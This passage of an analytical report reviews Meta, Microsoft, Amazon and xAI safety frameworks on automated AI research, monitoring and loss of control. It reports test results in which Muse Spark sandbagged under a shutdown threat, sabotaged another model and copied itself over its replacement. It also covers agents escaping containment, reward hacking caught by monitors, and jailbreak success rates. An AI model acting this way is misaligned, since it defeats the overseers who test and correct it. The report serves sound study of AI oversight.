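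Meta followed up with 20 of its own evaluations and found evidence that awareness had changed the model's behaviour in three. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the decision to release the model. Muse Spark identified 19.8 per cent of samples from public benchmarks as possible tests, compared with 2 per cent from internal ones, and Meta suggests that the public availability of the test materials may have contributed to the difference. If so, keeping more tests private would help, and the fall on Agentic Misalignment, a public test, should be read with caution, because a model may have learned to recognise the scenario rather than to be safer.

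A model may also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which is known as sandbagging. Meta told Muse Spark that a strong performance could get it restricted or shut down, but did not ask it to underperform. Its average score on chemical and biological questions fell by 2 to 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant on two of six sets of questions. Apollo found underperformance of 32 per cent in a different set-up that explicitly stated how test results would affect release. Meta calls its result "emerging evidence" of strategic behaviour, but thinks the risk is contained because the model hardly ever mentions being tested when it answers the questions that matter for release.

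Apollo's other tests come close to the scenario in which a misaligned agent corrupts its successor. When Apollo instructed Muse Spark to sabotage another model and left it unmonitored, it completed several short sabotage tasks. In a different test, the model learned that the company planned to shut it down and replace it with a successor whose goals matched the developers' intentions. When strongly instructed to achieve its own goal, it often copied itself to the successor's server and replaced the successor. Meta considers these tests too artificial to determine the risk rating. Because they use a strong prompt and lack realistic security, they are weak evidence of how often this would happen in real work. But they make it hard to believe that Muse Spark would be a trustworthy alignment researcher without close supervision.

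In August 2026, a month after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the public learned that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing. Meta measures two kinds of failure under loss of control, but neither covers this well, because a model can break into an outside company without speeding up AI research or deceiving a monitor. The nearest match is "loss of ability to contain AI", which the framework lists among the hazards that Meta does not yet know how to assess. Meta typically measures dangerous abilities before it adds safeguards, so a model is least restrained during testing. The framework commits Meta to updating a model's safety report promptly after a major incident.

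### Where AI already grades, tests and monitors at Meta

Meta uses AI to check other AI in several ways, most commonly through monitoring, although it never presents them as a strategy for alignment. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), a post that accompanied the new framework, describes automated systems that monitor live traffic for unexpected problems. The company also uses LlamaFirewall, a tool that screens a model's inputs and audits its reasoning for signs that an attacker has hijacked the model.

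During the April evaluations, AI monitors checked Muse Spark's reasoning for evidence that it had recognised a test. Another monitor looked for sandbagging, after Meta had instructed the model to answer some questions wrongly without revealing that it was doing so. That monitor caught 91 to 94 per cent of the successful attempts, with false alarms in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. In the hidden-task tests, the monitor was Google's Gemini 2.5. Meta also expects to need monitoring systems to analyse how its own staff use its most advanced models.

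Meta tested Muse Spark by having AI attackers hold long conversations with it, adjusting their approach as they went, to get it to break content rules. They succeeded 44.6 per cent of the time, compared with 31.7 per cent against Claude Opus 4.6. Meta also uses automated attacks in training to make the next version more resistant to them. The July report on Muse Spark 1.1 has a separate section on automated alignment assessment, as well as tests of honesty, sycophancy and scheming. It also includes Muse Spark's feedback on its own training data and interviews with the model before and during its use.

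Meta also uses AI for grading, and some of that grading is clerical. For the Contemplating report, an AI judge rescored correct answers that the automatic grader could not read because they were badly formatted. This kind of grading helps Meta measure a model accurately but has little to do with aligning it.

For that, Meta relies on principles that people write. It used to train models on one type of situation after another, teaching them, for instance, to refuse a request or point to a trusted source. According to the post, it has now turned its safety guidelines into testable principles and trained Muse Spark on the reasons behind them, so that the model can work out what to do in situations nobody foresaw. The company says this "doesn't replace human oversight; it elevates it".

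### Weston and Foerster's case for co-improvement

In a FAIR proposal, *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) argue that the field should stop aiming for AI that improves itself without people. Instead, they want developers to build AI that is good at doing AI research with people, from choosing the problem to analysing the results. As the AI got better at research, it would help people understand more, and they would help improve it. Weston and Foerster call this process co-improvement. They hope it will lead to co-superintelligence, in which people become more capable along with their machines.

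Weston and Foerster include safety and alignment in their table of research activities. Under that entry, humans and AI would use the whole research cycle to jointly develop and test methods, values and constitutions, which are written principles for how a model should behave. Weston and Foerster also suggest that AI could help find flaws in its own design, and that a system with superhuman ability in machine-learning theory might make provably safe AI possible.

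That makes AI more than an assistant, because it helps decide which values a model should have. But people take part at every step and don't have to accept its answers, so it is not an independent researcher. Without AI, the research would continue more slowly, though the hope of provably safe AI might be lost.

Weston and Foerster claim that their approach is both faster and safer than autonomous self-improvement. They say it is faster because people and AI are currently good at different things. Past breakthroughs needed new data and new methods together and took researchers years of wrong turns, and they argue that a good AI collaborator would shorten the search. They say it is safer because people can steer the work as it goes, whereas an autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal that leaves out human needs.

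The two arguments may not both hold for long. Weston and Foerster expect AI to outpace people in more and more areas. Once it does, waiting for a person to understand each step will slow research down, and a company in a race will be tempted to remove the person. Weston and Foerster give no reason why co-improvement would still be faster then. It might still be safer, but someone would have to choose safety over speed.

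Weston and Foerster also argue that many of today's harms come from models that are not capable enough. For example, jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, work because the model does not understand that it is being tricked. On this view, more capable models would be easier to make safe. Muse Spark's evaluation awareness is a counterexample, since a model that understands its situation better is harder to test. An AI collaborator that suggests flawed safety methods is also more dangerous the more convincing it is. Weston and Foerster accept that current AI is prone to misalignment, and rely on the people working with it to notice.

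### Testing whether people are still needed

FAIR researchers, including Weston, have since tested parts of the idea. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had Muse Spark 1.1 build benchmarks for AI research agents, with varying amounts of human help. A good benchmark is hard but fair, so low scores for the models attempting it are a good sign if the questions are valid.

Working alone, the agent made a benchmark on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100. The researchers then asked for one about peer review, in which a model judges whether a scientist's reply answers a reviewer's criticism. Claude scored 83.1 on the version the agent made with one sentence of direction from a person, and 65.9 on the version it made with a detailed specification and source material that a person had chosen. In another run, the agent stopped making progress, and the researchers gave one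 copy three pieces of practical advice. Muse Spark's score fell to 64.2 on that copy's benchmark and stayed at 88.1 on the one the agent finished alone.

The experiment was small, with ten tasks per benchmark and only one run in which the agent worked entirely alone. The detailed instructions also came with better source material, so it is unclear which helped more. The results do support Weston and Foerster's claim that people still improve AI research, at least for now, though Li and colleagues expect their findings to change as models get stronger. The results don't support Weston and Foerster's claim about safety, because harder benchmarks are not evidence that the collaboration produces safer AI.

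Muse Spark 1.1 also checked its own work. It built the benchmarks, attempted them, graded the answers and judged the quality of the benchmarks. Its checks caught answers that had leaked into files the models could read and a cited source that the agent had never retrieved, but they would probably miss any mistake that the agent itself tends to make. The researchers also had two outside models, Nvidia's Nemotron and Claude Opus 5, attempt the benchmarks, and withheld the results from the agent. That can reveal a different problem, in which the agent makes tasks that are hard only for the models it is working against.

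Li and colleagues' second experiment tested whether AI monitors can find cheating by research agents. These agents sometimes get a high score without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, an agent might write a file of fake results or train its model on the test questions. They collected 169 transcripts that contained cheating. In 41 of them the agent had cheated unprompted, and in the other 128 an AI had inserted the cheating into an honest transcript. They then asked AI monitors to find the exact commands responsible. The typical transcript has more than a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is a cheat.

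The monitors' scores combine how much of the cheating they found with how many of their flags were right. A monitor that flags three commands, one of which is the only cheat, scores 50 out of 100. Claude Opus 5 did best with 64.9, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder with 61.5. The task is harder than the one in Meta's April report, where a monitor caught over 90 per cent of sandbagging but only had to decide whether a transcript was suspicious. It is also closer to what monitoring automated research would involve. Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta released in September, was among the monitors tested. In Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026), Wang described the release as useful for future personal agents that "can work 24/7 on your behalf". Such agents would also produce long transcripts.

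FAIR gave AI agents 13 research tasks to produce transcripts in which to look for cheating, and one of the tasks is itself alignment research. In this weak-to-strong problem, a weaker model supervises a stronger one, as people would have to do with AI more capable than themselves. If agents cheat on a task like this and nobody notices, developers could adopt an alignment method that only appears to work. Li and colleagues add that the automated scores in such tasks also serve as training signals, so undetected cheating would teach the next agent to cheat.

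In the remaining two parts of their work, the researchers train agents to be better collaborators. One part uses simulated humans in place of real ones during training, and the other rewards clear writing using criteria that match expert judgement. Simulation is much cheaper than hiring people, but it weakens the idea a little because the agent learns to work with a model of a person rather than a real one.

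FAIR has therefore kept working on co-improvement, with access to Meta's latest models, but the company has not adopted the idea as policy. The framework appeared four months after Weston and Foerster's paper and contains neither the term "co-improvement" nor any plan for AI to take part in safety research. Zuckerberg's August essay relies on a balance of power between many agents. Weston and Foerster want people and AI to write a model's values together, but Meta says that its own teams "design the principles that guide model behavior".

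## Microsoft and Amazon: automated AI research as a danger to be measured

Microsoft and Amazon, like Meta, treat AI's ability to do AI research as a danger, and each tests its models for it under its own framework. Microsoft requires extra safeguards once a model can do several days of human work by itself, while Amazon's threshold is a model that can fully replace human researchers. Neither framework gives AI a role in alignment research. Microsoft's leaders have also argued for limits on the kind of AI that companies build, and those limits leave little room for AI that does alignment research on its own.

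### Microsoft's four levels of autonomy

The current version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* dates from February 2026, a year after the first. It covers five dangerous capabilities: helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; attacking computer systems; "advanced autonomy"; loss of control; and manipulating people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. Automated AI research falls under advanced autonomy, which Microsoft defines as the ability to complete expert-level tasks autonomously. The framework sorts models into four levels.

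| Level | What the model can do by itself |
|---|---|
| Low | A few basic tasks, including software tasks that take a person less than an hour |
| Medium | More complex tasks, including software work worth a few hours of human labour, though a person must step in when complex errors occur or the environment changes |
| High | A range of general tasks worth several days of human labour, correcting complex errors itself, or the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level |
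| Critical | The whole AI research pipeline at a fraction of the cost of human labour, greatly speeding up AI research |

Microsoft releases models at the two lower levels under its ordinary responsible-AI rules, but requires further review and safeguards before releasing models at the two upper levels.

The line between Medium and High matters now because OpenAI's "research intern" can already do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, which is roughly where High begins. But Microsoft does not specify how many kinds of task make up "a range" or what percentage is a "vast majority", so its evaluators would have to decide. The company prefers qualitative thresholds because methods for assessing these risks are still immature and it wants to apply the thresholds flexibly to different models. As a result, outsiders cannot tell whether it has applied them fairly. Meta's numerical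 thresholds are also open to criticism, but readers can compare a model's score with them.

A model reaches the Critical level only if it fully automates AI research, does it far more cheaply than people can, and greatly speeds it up. A model that automated nine tenths of the pipeline would probably stay at High. The difference between the levels matters little for release, because Microsoft requires review and safeguards at both. But Microsoft expects to need tighter security for Critical models, such as tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the networks that hold them.

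Microsoft assigns the levels in two stages. It first screens its most advanced models with benchmarks of six general skills, including software engineering and autonomous planning. It uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70 per cent, so that improvements can still show. It screens each model during and after the main training run, after later training and before release, and then at least every six months. If a model does well enough, evaluators test it directly for the dangerous capabilities. They try to bring out everything it can do, for instance by fine-tuning it on the task, giving it tools or having several copies work together.

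The screening applies to models covered by the frontier AI laws of the European Union, California and New York. It also applies to models that Microsoft substantially retrains, meaning with more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Models that OpenAI trained and Microsoft only sells apparently are not screened, though Microsoft's general AI rules still apply to them.

### Safeguards, the pause and loss of control

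Most of the safeguards that Microsoft gives as examples protect against users who want to do harm. The company trains models to refuse dangerous requests, documents their limits for customers, monitors for abuse and releases new models to trusted users first. These measures suit weapons risks much better than the risks of automated AI research. Microsoft loses nothing when a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, but a model that refused to do AI research would lose much of its value, and the people most likely to want that research are the company's own engineers.

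Microsoft's security rules have a similar gap. For a model rated High, the company would restrict access to the model's files, with exceptions for core research, safety and security teams. This would help prevent theft, but it would not stop a core research team from using the model to build a successor faster than anyone can test it, which is the danger Meta describes.

The promise to pause is broader. If Microsoft finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it will pause both development and deployment until mitigation practices catch up. Two months after Microsoft published this, Meta replaced "Stop" with "Develop with mitigations", so on paper Microsoft now has the firmer commitment. That commitment still depends on the company's judgement. Executive officers, or people they delegate to, decide on release after considering whether the safeguards have reduced the risk to Medium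 or lower and whether the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Outside experts may take part in the evaluations, but the framework gives no outside body the power to order a pause.

Microsoft sets no levels or thresholds for loss of control, which it added in February 2026 together with manipulation. It attributes the revision to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and to new laws in New York and California. Its definition covers models that escape human control after deployment through "adaptive, deceptive, or self-reinforcing mechanisms". Microsoft writes that it is researching how to evaluate models for this risk before deployment and how to set criteria for accepting it.

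Microsoft has not yet defined its risk levels for loss of control, and admitting this is arguably better than inventing a number. Meta tolerates harmful actions in up to half of the runs of one test, and Apollo's findings on evaluation awareness suggest that such a score may mean little. But Microsoft's framework bases safeguards on ratings, with more required for a model rated High than for one rated Medium, and no model can be rated for loss of control until the levels are defined. Until then, only Microsoft's general promise to pause applies, and it includes no test for when the risk has become too great. Microsoft committed to discussing improvements at least every twelve months, so the next discussion is due by February 2027.

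Microsoft does not name AI in any of the four roles in this framework, and it uses the verb "align" only for regulations and industry standards. Its abuse monitoring and adversarial testing may well rely on AI, but a document of this kind would not necessarily mention it. Such details would more naturally appear in the information that Microsoft promises to publish about each model's evaluations.

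### Suleyman's humanist superintelligence

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's Microsoft AI division, has been more explicit about alignment. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he announced a new superintelligence team under his leadership and described the kind of system it would build.

He distinguishes containing a system, which means securing and controlling it, from aligning it, which means making it "care" enough about people not to harm them. He asks how anyone could contain, "let alone" align, a system whose purpose is to keep getting smarter than us. The wording implies that alignment is harder, and that developers who cannot contain a system should not count on its good intentions.

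Suleyman worries mainly about self-improvement. A superintelligence that could keep improving itself would change after its developers had tested it, so they would have to contain and align it "constantly, in perpetuity". Every other laboratory, start-up and government would have to do the same. He writes that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met has a reassuring answer to how to guarantee safety.

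He therefore wants to build what he calls humanist superintelligence instead, a series of systems that are each far better than people in one field and have real restrictions on their autonomy. His main example is medical diagnosis. Microsoft's MAI-DxO system solved 85 per cent of the case challenges published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while human doctors solve about 20 per cent at most. Suleyman argues that more focused systems like this are easier to contain and align.

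He rejects an "unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy", but he does not say outright that nobody should build a self-improving system. He writes that until someone can show how to keep superintelligence safe, people need to understand the paths both towards it and away from it. A year later he told Axios more bluntly, "If we can't align it we should not build it," according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026).

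The 2026 rule is stricter than the earlier essay, which leaves open whether people might tolerate a system that they had contained but not aligned. Under the rule, they should not build it. The change may reflect the incidents of that summer, or he may have been using "align" loosely to mean "control". Either way, the rule makes progress on alignment a condition for building more powerful systems, so the question of who will do the research becomes more pressing.

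He concedes one of the two weak points in his proposal, which is that developers of less safe superintelligence may be able to move faster than those who accept limits. He writes that companies and governments will have to coordinate. By September 2026 he was saying that it was time for the top laboratories to coordinate on safety, which would mean telling third parties how capable their models are (Herrera 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*).

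The idea of a limited field is also weak. Suleyman calls MAI-DxO an "orchestrator", a system that coordinates other AI models, and a system with a narrow use can still have broad abilities. Alignment research fits the idea particularly badly, because a superhuman specialist in it could also help build the more powerful general systems he wants to limit.

### What containment leaves for AI to do

Suleyman calls provable, robust containment and alignment "the urgent challenge facing humanity in the 21st century". Yet he lists AI companions, medicine and clean energy as the fields in which humanist superintelligence will matter, and does not propose using AI for alignment. One reason may be that he hopes to avoid depending on a solution, since he writes that humanist superintelligence would serve people's interests "regardless of the status of frontier safety and alignment research". This claim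 is more plausible for a diagnostic system than for a system that can improve itself.

His argument allows modest uses of AI. An AI grader has a narrow job and needs no autonomy, and a research assistant that runs an experiment and reports back to a person also stays within his limits. He would have much more trouble with an AI researcher on whom the whole plan depends, since it would need a high degree of autonomy and its purpose would be to align systems more capable than itself. A Microsoft model that could do this work would probably also reach the High level of advanced autonomy, and perhaps the Critical one.

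Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, went further on containment in a post on X on 10 October 2026. He argued that companies should treat the most advanced models as possible insider risks, the security term for employees who might turn against their employer. "We must assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start," he wrote, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Nadella says AI models need an emergency brake*. He wants an authorised person to be able to stop any model in the middle of a task. He also wants companies to keep the controls outside the model, separate the model from the software that directs its work, and record every meaningful action in tamper-proof logs that people can read. The post expresses his personal view and does not announce company policy.

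Nadella also wrote that people cannot treat superintelligence as "nested black boxes" and simply accept or reject its answers. This is a good objection to an automated alignment researcher. If people cannot follow how it reached its conclusion, they can only accept or reject it, and a wrong decision could affect every later model.

His logs, however, might create a need for AI. Anthropic's staff already read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts that its monitors flag, and if a company recorded every meaningful action of every agent, only machines could read most of the record. Nadella's assumption would then apply to those machines. Tamper-proof logs would prevent a model from rewriting its history, but they would not help if the monitor overlooked something or deliberately withheld it.

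Containment also has a poor recent record. OpenAI had meant to confine the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and they got out. Nadella would presumably reply that the containment was too weak, and he does call for more advanced containment technology as models improve. LeCun makes the same point about leaky sandboxes. But then more capable models need stronger containment, and a company that relies on containment has to keep improving it as fast as its models improve.

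In addition to using external controls, Microsoft commits its models to accepting human intervention and shutdown in its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft’s AI boss warns we’re ‘crossing a threshold’*. The company has indicated that it would give up some capabilities if necessary. An emergency brake is meant to stop a model regardless of the model's goals, but a developer that promises its model will accept shutdown has to train it to do so, even when shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task. This is the alignment problem in Russell's example of the coffee robot.

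### Amazon's threshold

Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework, written with feedback from METR, in early 2025, around the time of the AI summit in Paris. It has three thresholds, for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. A model reaches the third when it can replace human researchers, "fully automating the research, development, and deployment of frontier models" that carry a severe risk. Amazon's examples of such risk are faster development of more dangerous weapons and of new cyberattack methods.

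Amazon's threshold is close to Microsoft's Critical level, and Amazon has nothing that corresponds to Microsoft's High level. A model that did most of a research team's work but still needed a few people would not cross Amazon's threshold. The definition treats automated research as dangerous because it could produce models that help people make weapons or attack computers. Amazon has no threshold for loss of control.

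Amazon's own researchers describe the danger more broadly than its threshold does. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* that models could set off cycles in which each one improves the next with little human oversight, and that misaligned cycles could lead to covert sabotage. This resembles Pistillo and colleagues' worst case, which does not appear in the threshold.

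Amazon also mentions a benefit in its framework, saying that automating AI research could speed up the discovery of AI capabilities "critical for solving global challenges". This is more positive than anything in Microsoft's section on autonomy, but Amazon does not include alignment among those challenges.

If a model crosses any of the three thresholds, Amazon will not release it until it has suitable safeguards. The framework lists five safety measures that the company already uses:

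- reviewing training data and removing material that could lead to unsafe behaviour
- alignment training
- filters that block or rewrite harmful requests and answers
- training that makes a model resistant to customers who try to undo its safety training
- procedures for responding to incidents

Amazon also lists security measures, such as isolated networks and encrypted model files. Like Microsoft's list, Amazon's is better suited to misuse than to automated research. Amazon says its safety measures are meant to stop users from eliciting a dangerous capability after release. They would not affect Amazon's own staff, who could be using the model to develop its successor before its release. Microsoft promises to pause development if it cannot mitigate a risk, whereas Amazon's commitment covers only deployment.

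The safeguards can also fail at their intended purpose. Nemesys Insights, an outside evaluator, gave Nova Premier 120 questions related to biological weapons. The model answered 78 of them directly, including 44 that experts had said it should definitely refuse. Nemesys concluded that the model had an ability necessary, though not sufficient, for crossing the weapons threshold.

AI might have a role in Amazon's alignment training. Amazon says it uses "automated methods" to make sure that models meet its responsible-AI objectives, and names two techniques. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns from example answers. In learning with human feedback, it learns from people's judgements of its answers, usually with the help of a second AI model trained to predict those judgements. If Amazon follows the usual practice, it uses an AI grader that learns from human judgements. "Automated methods"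 could also refer to ordinary software.

Amazon also uses an automated assessor instead of human judgement to score benchmarks. This helps it measure models but does not show whether AI helps to align them.

Unlike Microsoft, Amazon devotes part of its framework to developing new safety measures, including "cutting-edge alignment techniques". It plans to pursue these through research awards, university centres, its AGI laboratory in San Francisco and a competition called the Trusted AI Challenge. All of this concerns human experts. Amazon had an obvious place to mention AI as an assistant or researcher, so its omission is somewhat stronger evidence than Microsoft's. Still, the framework dates from a time when AI agents were much weaker, and Amazon promised to revisit it at least once a year.

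### How Amazon tested Nova Premier and Nova 2.0 Lite

Amazon has published tests of two models against the research threshold. The first, Nova Premier, was its most capable model in mid-2025. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) covers the second, a later reasoning model. Both evaluations used RE-Bench, METR's set of open-ended machine-learning tasks, in which an agent receives partly finished code, limited computing power and a goal, and works by itself. Both reports describe the same three tasks.

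| Task | Nova Premier (July 2025) | Nova 2.0 Lite (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a language model with a corrupted embedding table, which turns text into numbers | Worked out the model's dimensions from error messages, but submitted a file that crashed during scoring | Copied data from a smaller working model without checking that the sizes matched, and failed |
| Speed up a training script without changing the model it produces | Found several sensible settings to change, with no final result reported | Failed the check for changes at first, then found a valid solution by trial and error |
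| Build a language model using only a short list of permitted operations | Got a rewritten model to run after several crashes, but did no better than the starting model | Tried one design after another and missed the training that a valid submission needed |

The reports contain no overall RE-Bench score for either model, so it is impossible to say whether Nova 2.0 Lite was closer to the threshold than Nova Premier. The descriptions are also inconclusive, since each model did better than the other on some tasks. The lack of scores hardly affects the verdict, because full automation is such a distant threshold, but it does matter for early warning. Amazon has no intermediate level, so the trend in scores would be the only sign that a model was getting close.

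Krishna and colleagues praise Nova Premier's "methodical problem-solving and reliable code execution". METR judged the model's work more harshly after examining transcripts from six tasks and rescoring the submissions by hand. It found that every submission either did not work or did materially worse than the reference solution. METR agreed with Amazon that the model had not crossed the threshold, and thought that better prompts or modest extra training were unlikely to change this.

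Amazon also used AI to test Nova Premier. One AI agent invented scenarios and placed several copies of the model in them, each with its own role and tools, to work towards a complex research goal. A panel of AI judges then scored how safely the copies behaved, checking for problems such as unsafe use of tools and attempts to get around safeguards. Over 100 rounds, the panel flagged 32.2 per cent of the Nova Premier copies and found at least one problem in 56 per cent of the scenarios. The rates for the older Nova Pro were 17.4 and 33 per cent.

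The newer model drew almost twice as many flags. Amazon says a more capable model has more complex interactions and is therefore more likely to do something that a judge will flag. It adds that on review none of the behaviour crossed a critical threshold. But the threshold concerns whether a model can replace researchers, so unsafe behaviour, however bad, could not cross it unless the model was also capable of replacing them. Amazon's framework has no category for what the test shows about alignment.

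METR looked at logs from these simulations too, and saw no precursors of sabotage, reward hacking or strategic deception. It noted that Amazon's content filters had been running and recommended repeating some of the tests without them, because poor results might otherwise come from the filters, or from a model holding back, rather than from a lack of ability.

The Nova 2.0 Lite report does not describe a multi-agent simulation. METR again concluded that the model was below the threshold, this time mainly from RE-Bench transcripts and benchmark scores that Amazon supplied. Amazon also gave METR information to help rule out that testers had seriously underestimated the model, and to put an upper bound on the delay between internal use and public release. The delay matters because a company that uses a strong model for months before releasing it has already taken whatever risk comes with automated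 research. The framework sets no limit on that period.

Amazon sometimes strengthens safeguards even when a model is below a threshold. In a study with nearly 800 participants, Nemesys found that Nova 2.0 Lite gave people meaningful help with the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack, but still judged the model below the overall weapons threshold. Amazon improved its filters and monitoring in response. Krishna and colleagues report no similar step for AI research, where the model's failures gave Amazon less reason to take one.

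### Ergo and Amazon's public position

These evaluations describe models that Amazon is retiring. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*, reported in July that the company was discontinuing most of the range, including Premier, to concentrate on a single new frontier model. On 1 December Amazon introduced Ergo, an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify.

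Ergo is good at software and weaker at research. Amazon (2026) reports that it scored 24.5 on FrontierML, a machine-learning benchmark, compared with 57.5 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 42.9 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 6.4 for the previous generation's GPT-5.5. On Amazon's internal test of very long tasks, Ergo completed 20.5 per cent, compared with 60.1 per cent for Opus 5.5. Ergo therefore seems unlikely to fully automate frontier research when stronger models still need people.

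Its release does strain the framework, though, because Amazon can run filters, and change them after an incident, only on models it hosts. A downloaded model has only the safeguards Amazon built in during training, above all its resistance to retraining. If a later open-weight model came near the research threshold, Amazon would have to be much surer of these safeguards than it needs to be today.

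Amazon has made few public statements about loss of control. In September 2026, after the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had all backed a more measured pace, a spokesperson told Reuters that Amazon did not see "a choice between progress and safety" and that models should be released when they are ready, after "rigorous testing and strong safeguards". The Reuters report, published in The Straits Times as *Amazon enters AI safety fray, calls for "rigorous testing," safeguards*, noted that Amazon had stopped short of calling for a slowdown. Amazon's answers to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, in which companies describe how they manage AI risk, have the same emphasis on thresholds, evaluations and safeguards.

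In November Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud division AWS, said that AI safety cannot rely on an "emergency brake". He also called on companies to be bold in deploying AI, according to *Get the foundation right* (Moore, 2026). A month earlier, Nadella had used the same image to argue for a brake.

Microsoft's and Amazon's engineering approaches are more alike than their slogans. At its December conference, AWS announced Greenlight, a service that uses automated reasoning to define and enforce rules for AI agents. Greenlight enforces the rules from outside the agent's own environment, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils Ergo AI Model and Agent Security Tools at AWS re:Invent* (2026). Nadella recommends the same separation. Delta Air Lines is working with Greenlight on rebooking flights, a task for which a company can write down what an agent may do. Such rules would be much harder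 to write for an agent doing open-ended research, whose worst failure might be a subtly misleading result that breaks no rule.

### A capability with no assigned use

Microsoft would notice automated AI research earlier than Amazon, when a model can work independently for several days. Microsoft also promises to pause development as well as release. Amazon's advantage is its outside review by METR, which lets readers compare the company's description of a model with someone else's. Neither framework explains what the company would do with a model that passed its test for automated research, beyond protecting the model and limiting its release.

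The companies could use such a model for safety work without breaking any rule in either document. Under Amazon's framework, the company would not release the model publicly until safeguards were in place, but its own alignment researchers could presumably keep using it. Microsoft's case is harder because it would pause until mitigation practices had improved, and the model that caused the pause might well be the best tool available for improving them. Microsoft's framework does not specify whether using the model for that purpose would breach the pause, or who would do the work without it.

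## xAI: scalable oversight named but not explained

xAI, which Elon Musk founded and SpaceX bought in February 2026, names a form of AI-assisted alignment in its safety framework, unlike Microsoft and Amazon. In the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) writes that its practice on loss of control "centers around scalable model oversight", along with training against deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) and testing AI agents in sandboxes. But xAI does not explain in the document what the oversight consists of.

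### What overseeing Grok would take

The work of xAI's Grok models shows why people might need AI to check AI. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) describes how the company asked an early version of the model to speed up xAI's chat service. In five hours the model worked through 297 possible changes to the software and submitted seven as improvements, three of which now run in the live product. An engineer can read seven changes, but would need far longer to find out whether the model tested the other 290 honestly. If hundreds of agents worked like this every day, nobody could check all their work unaided.

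To oversee such work, a company would need a method, such as debate or an AI critic that points reviewers to suspicious steps. It would have to choose an overseer model that it has some reason to believe doesn't share the worker's flaws. It would also need to test the method, for instance by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch with and without the AI's help. Finally, someone would have to read what the system flags and have the authority to stop the agent.

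In the June framework, xAI names no method or overseeing model for scalable oversight, publishes no test results and assigns the work to no team, although it does appoint "risk owners" for the risks it identifies. It says only a little more about its other safeguards. xAI uses "a set of benchmarks" for loss of control, but it doesn't name them or give the scores that would count as failure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) includes xAI among the companies whose updated frameworks "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds". Meta, by contrast, published how often its sandbagging monitor caught the model and how often it raised a false alarm.

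xAI does promise to develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. On paper that reaches as far as Microsoft's promise to pause. But xAI bases the judgement partly on "risk tiers" that it does not set out, so outsiders cannot tell what would make a risk unacceptable.

In the same document, xAI calls loss-of-control scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". It argues that many of them, such as a superintelligent system escaping its developers, assume abilities like hacking that the company already tracks to prevent misuse. This is compatible with a focus on oversight, because if nobody can list in advance the ways an AI might go wrong, watching what it does is a better precaution than preparing for one scenario. Still, a company that regards a danger as hypothetical has less reason to pay for an expensive defence against it. The safeguards against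 misuse are also of limited help, since training Grok to refuse hackers' requests does little about a model that attacks somebody unasked, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face the following month.

The framework's four main risk areas are weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Automated AI research is not among them, though xAI leaves itself room to add other areas. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all measure AI's ability to do such research as a danger, so for now xAI is the exception among the four American companies.

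### Four versions in sixteen months

In February 2025 xAI published a draft policy for future models, and in August xAI (2025) replaced it with a working policy. That December xAI (2025) revised the policy to comply with a new California law and gave it its present name, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. The June 2026 version takes its four risk areas from the European Union's code of practice.

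| Version | Limits for loss of control | Tracking how much of its own code Grok writes | Scalable oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | Example limits for lying, seeking power, spreading similar AIs and resisting correction | Included | Absent |
| August 2025 | A model must lie in less than half of its answers on MASK | Included | Absent |
| December 2025 | The same limit, plus a review before wide internal use | Included | Absent |
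| June 2026 | No numerical limit | Absent | Named |

The draft was the most specific of the four about what might go wrong. It included tests of what a model values, and one example limit was a negative correlation between how much the model values an outcome and how much coercive power that outcome gives it. A model within that limit would generally prefer outcomes that give it less power to force people to do things. xAI admitted that its plans for loss of control were "not yet fully developed".

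By August xAI had removed the tests of values and the admission, and had added the passage about speculative scenarios, which has barely changed since. But it had also turned its example limit on lying into a firm condition for deployment. It warned that AI systems might develop values at odds with human interests and do widespread harm, and that a model might behave differently if it recognised a test.

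In June 2026 xAI removed both warnings and the limit on lying. The same revision added the term "scalable oversight" to the framework while removing two of the best reasons for wanting it, though it does define loss of control more clearly than earlier versions did. xAI also cut the December promise to review risks "like oversight evasion" before giving its own staff wide access to a model. That is an odd cut for a framework that now centres on oversight, especially since those staff would be the ones using Grok to build its successor.

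### A research aim from 2023

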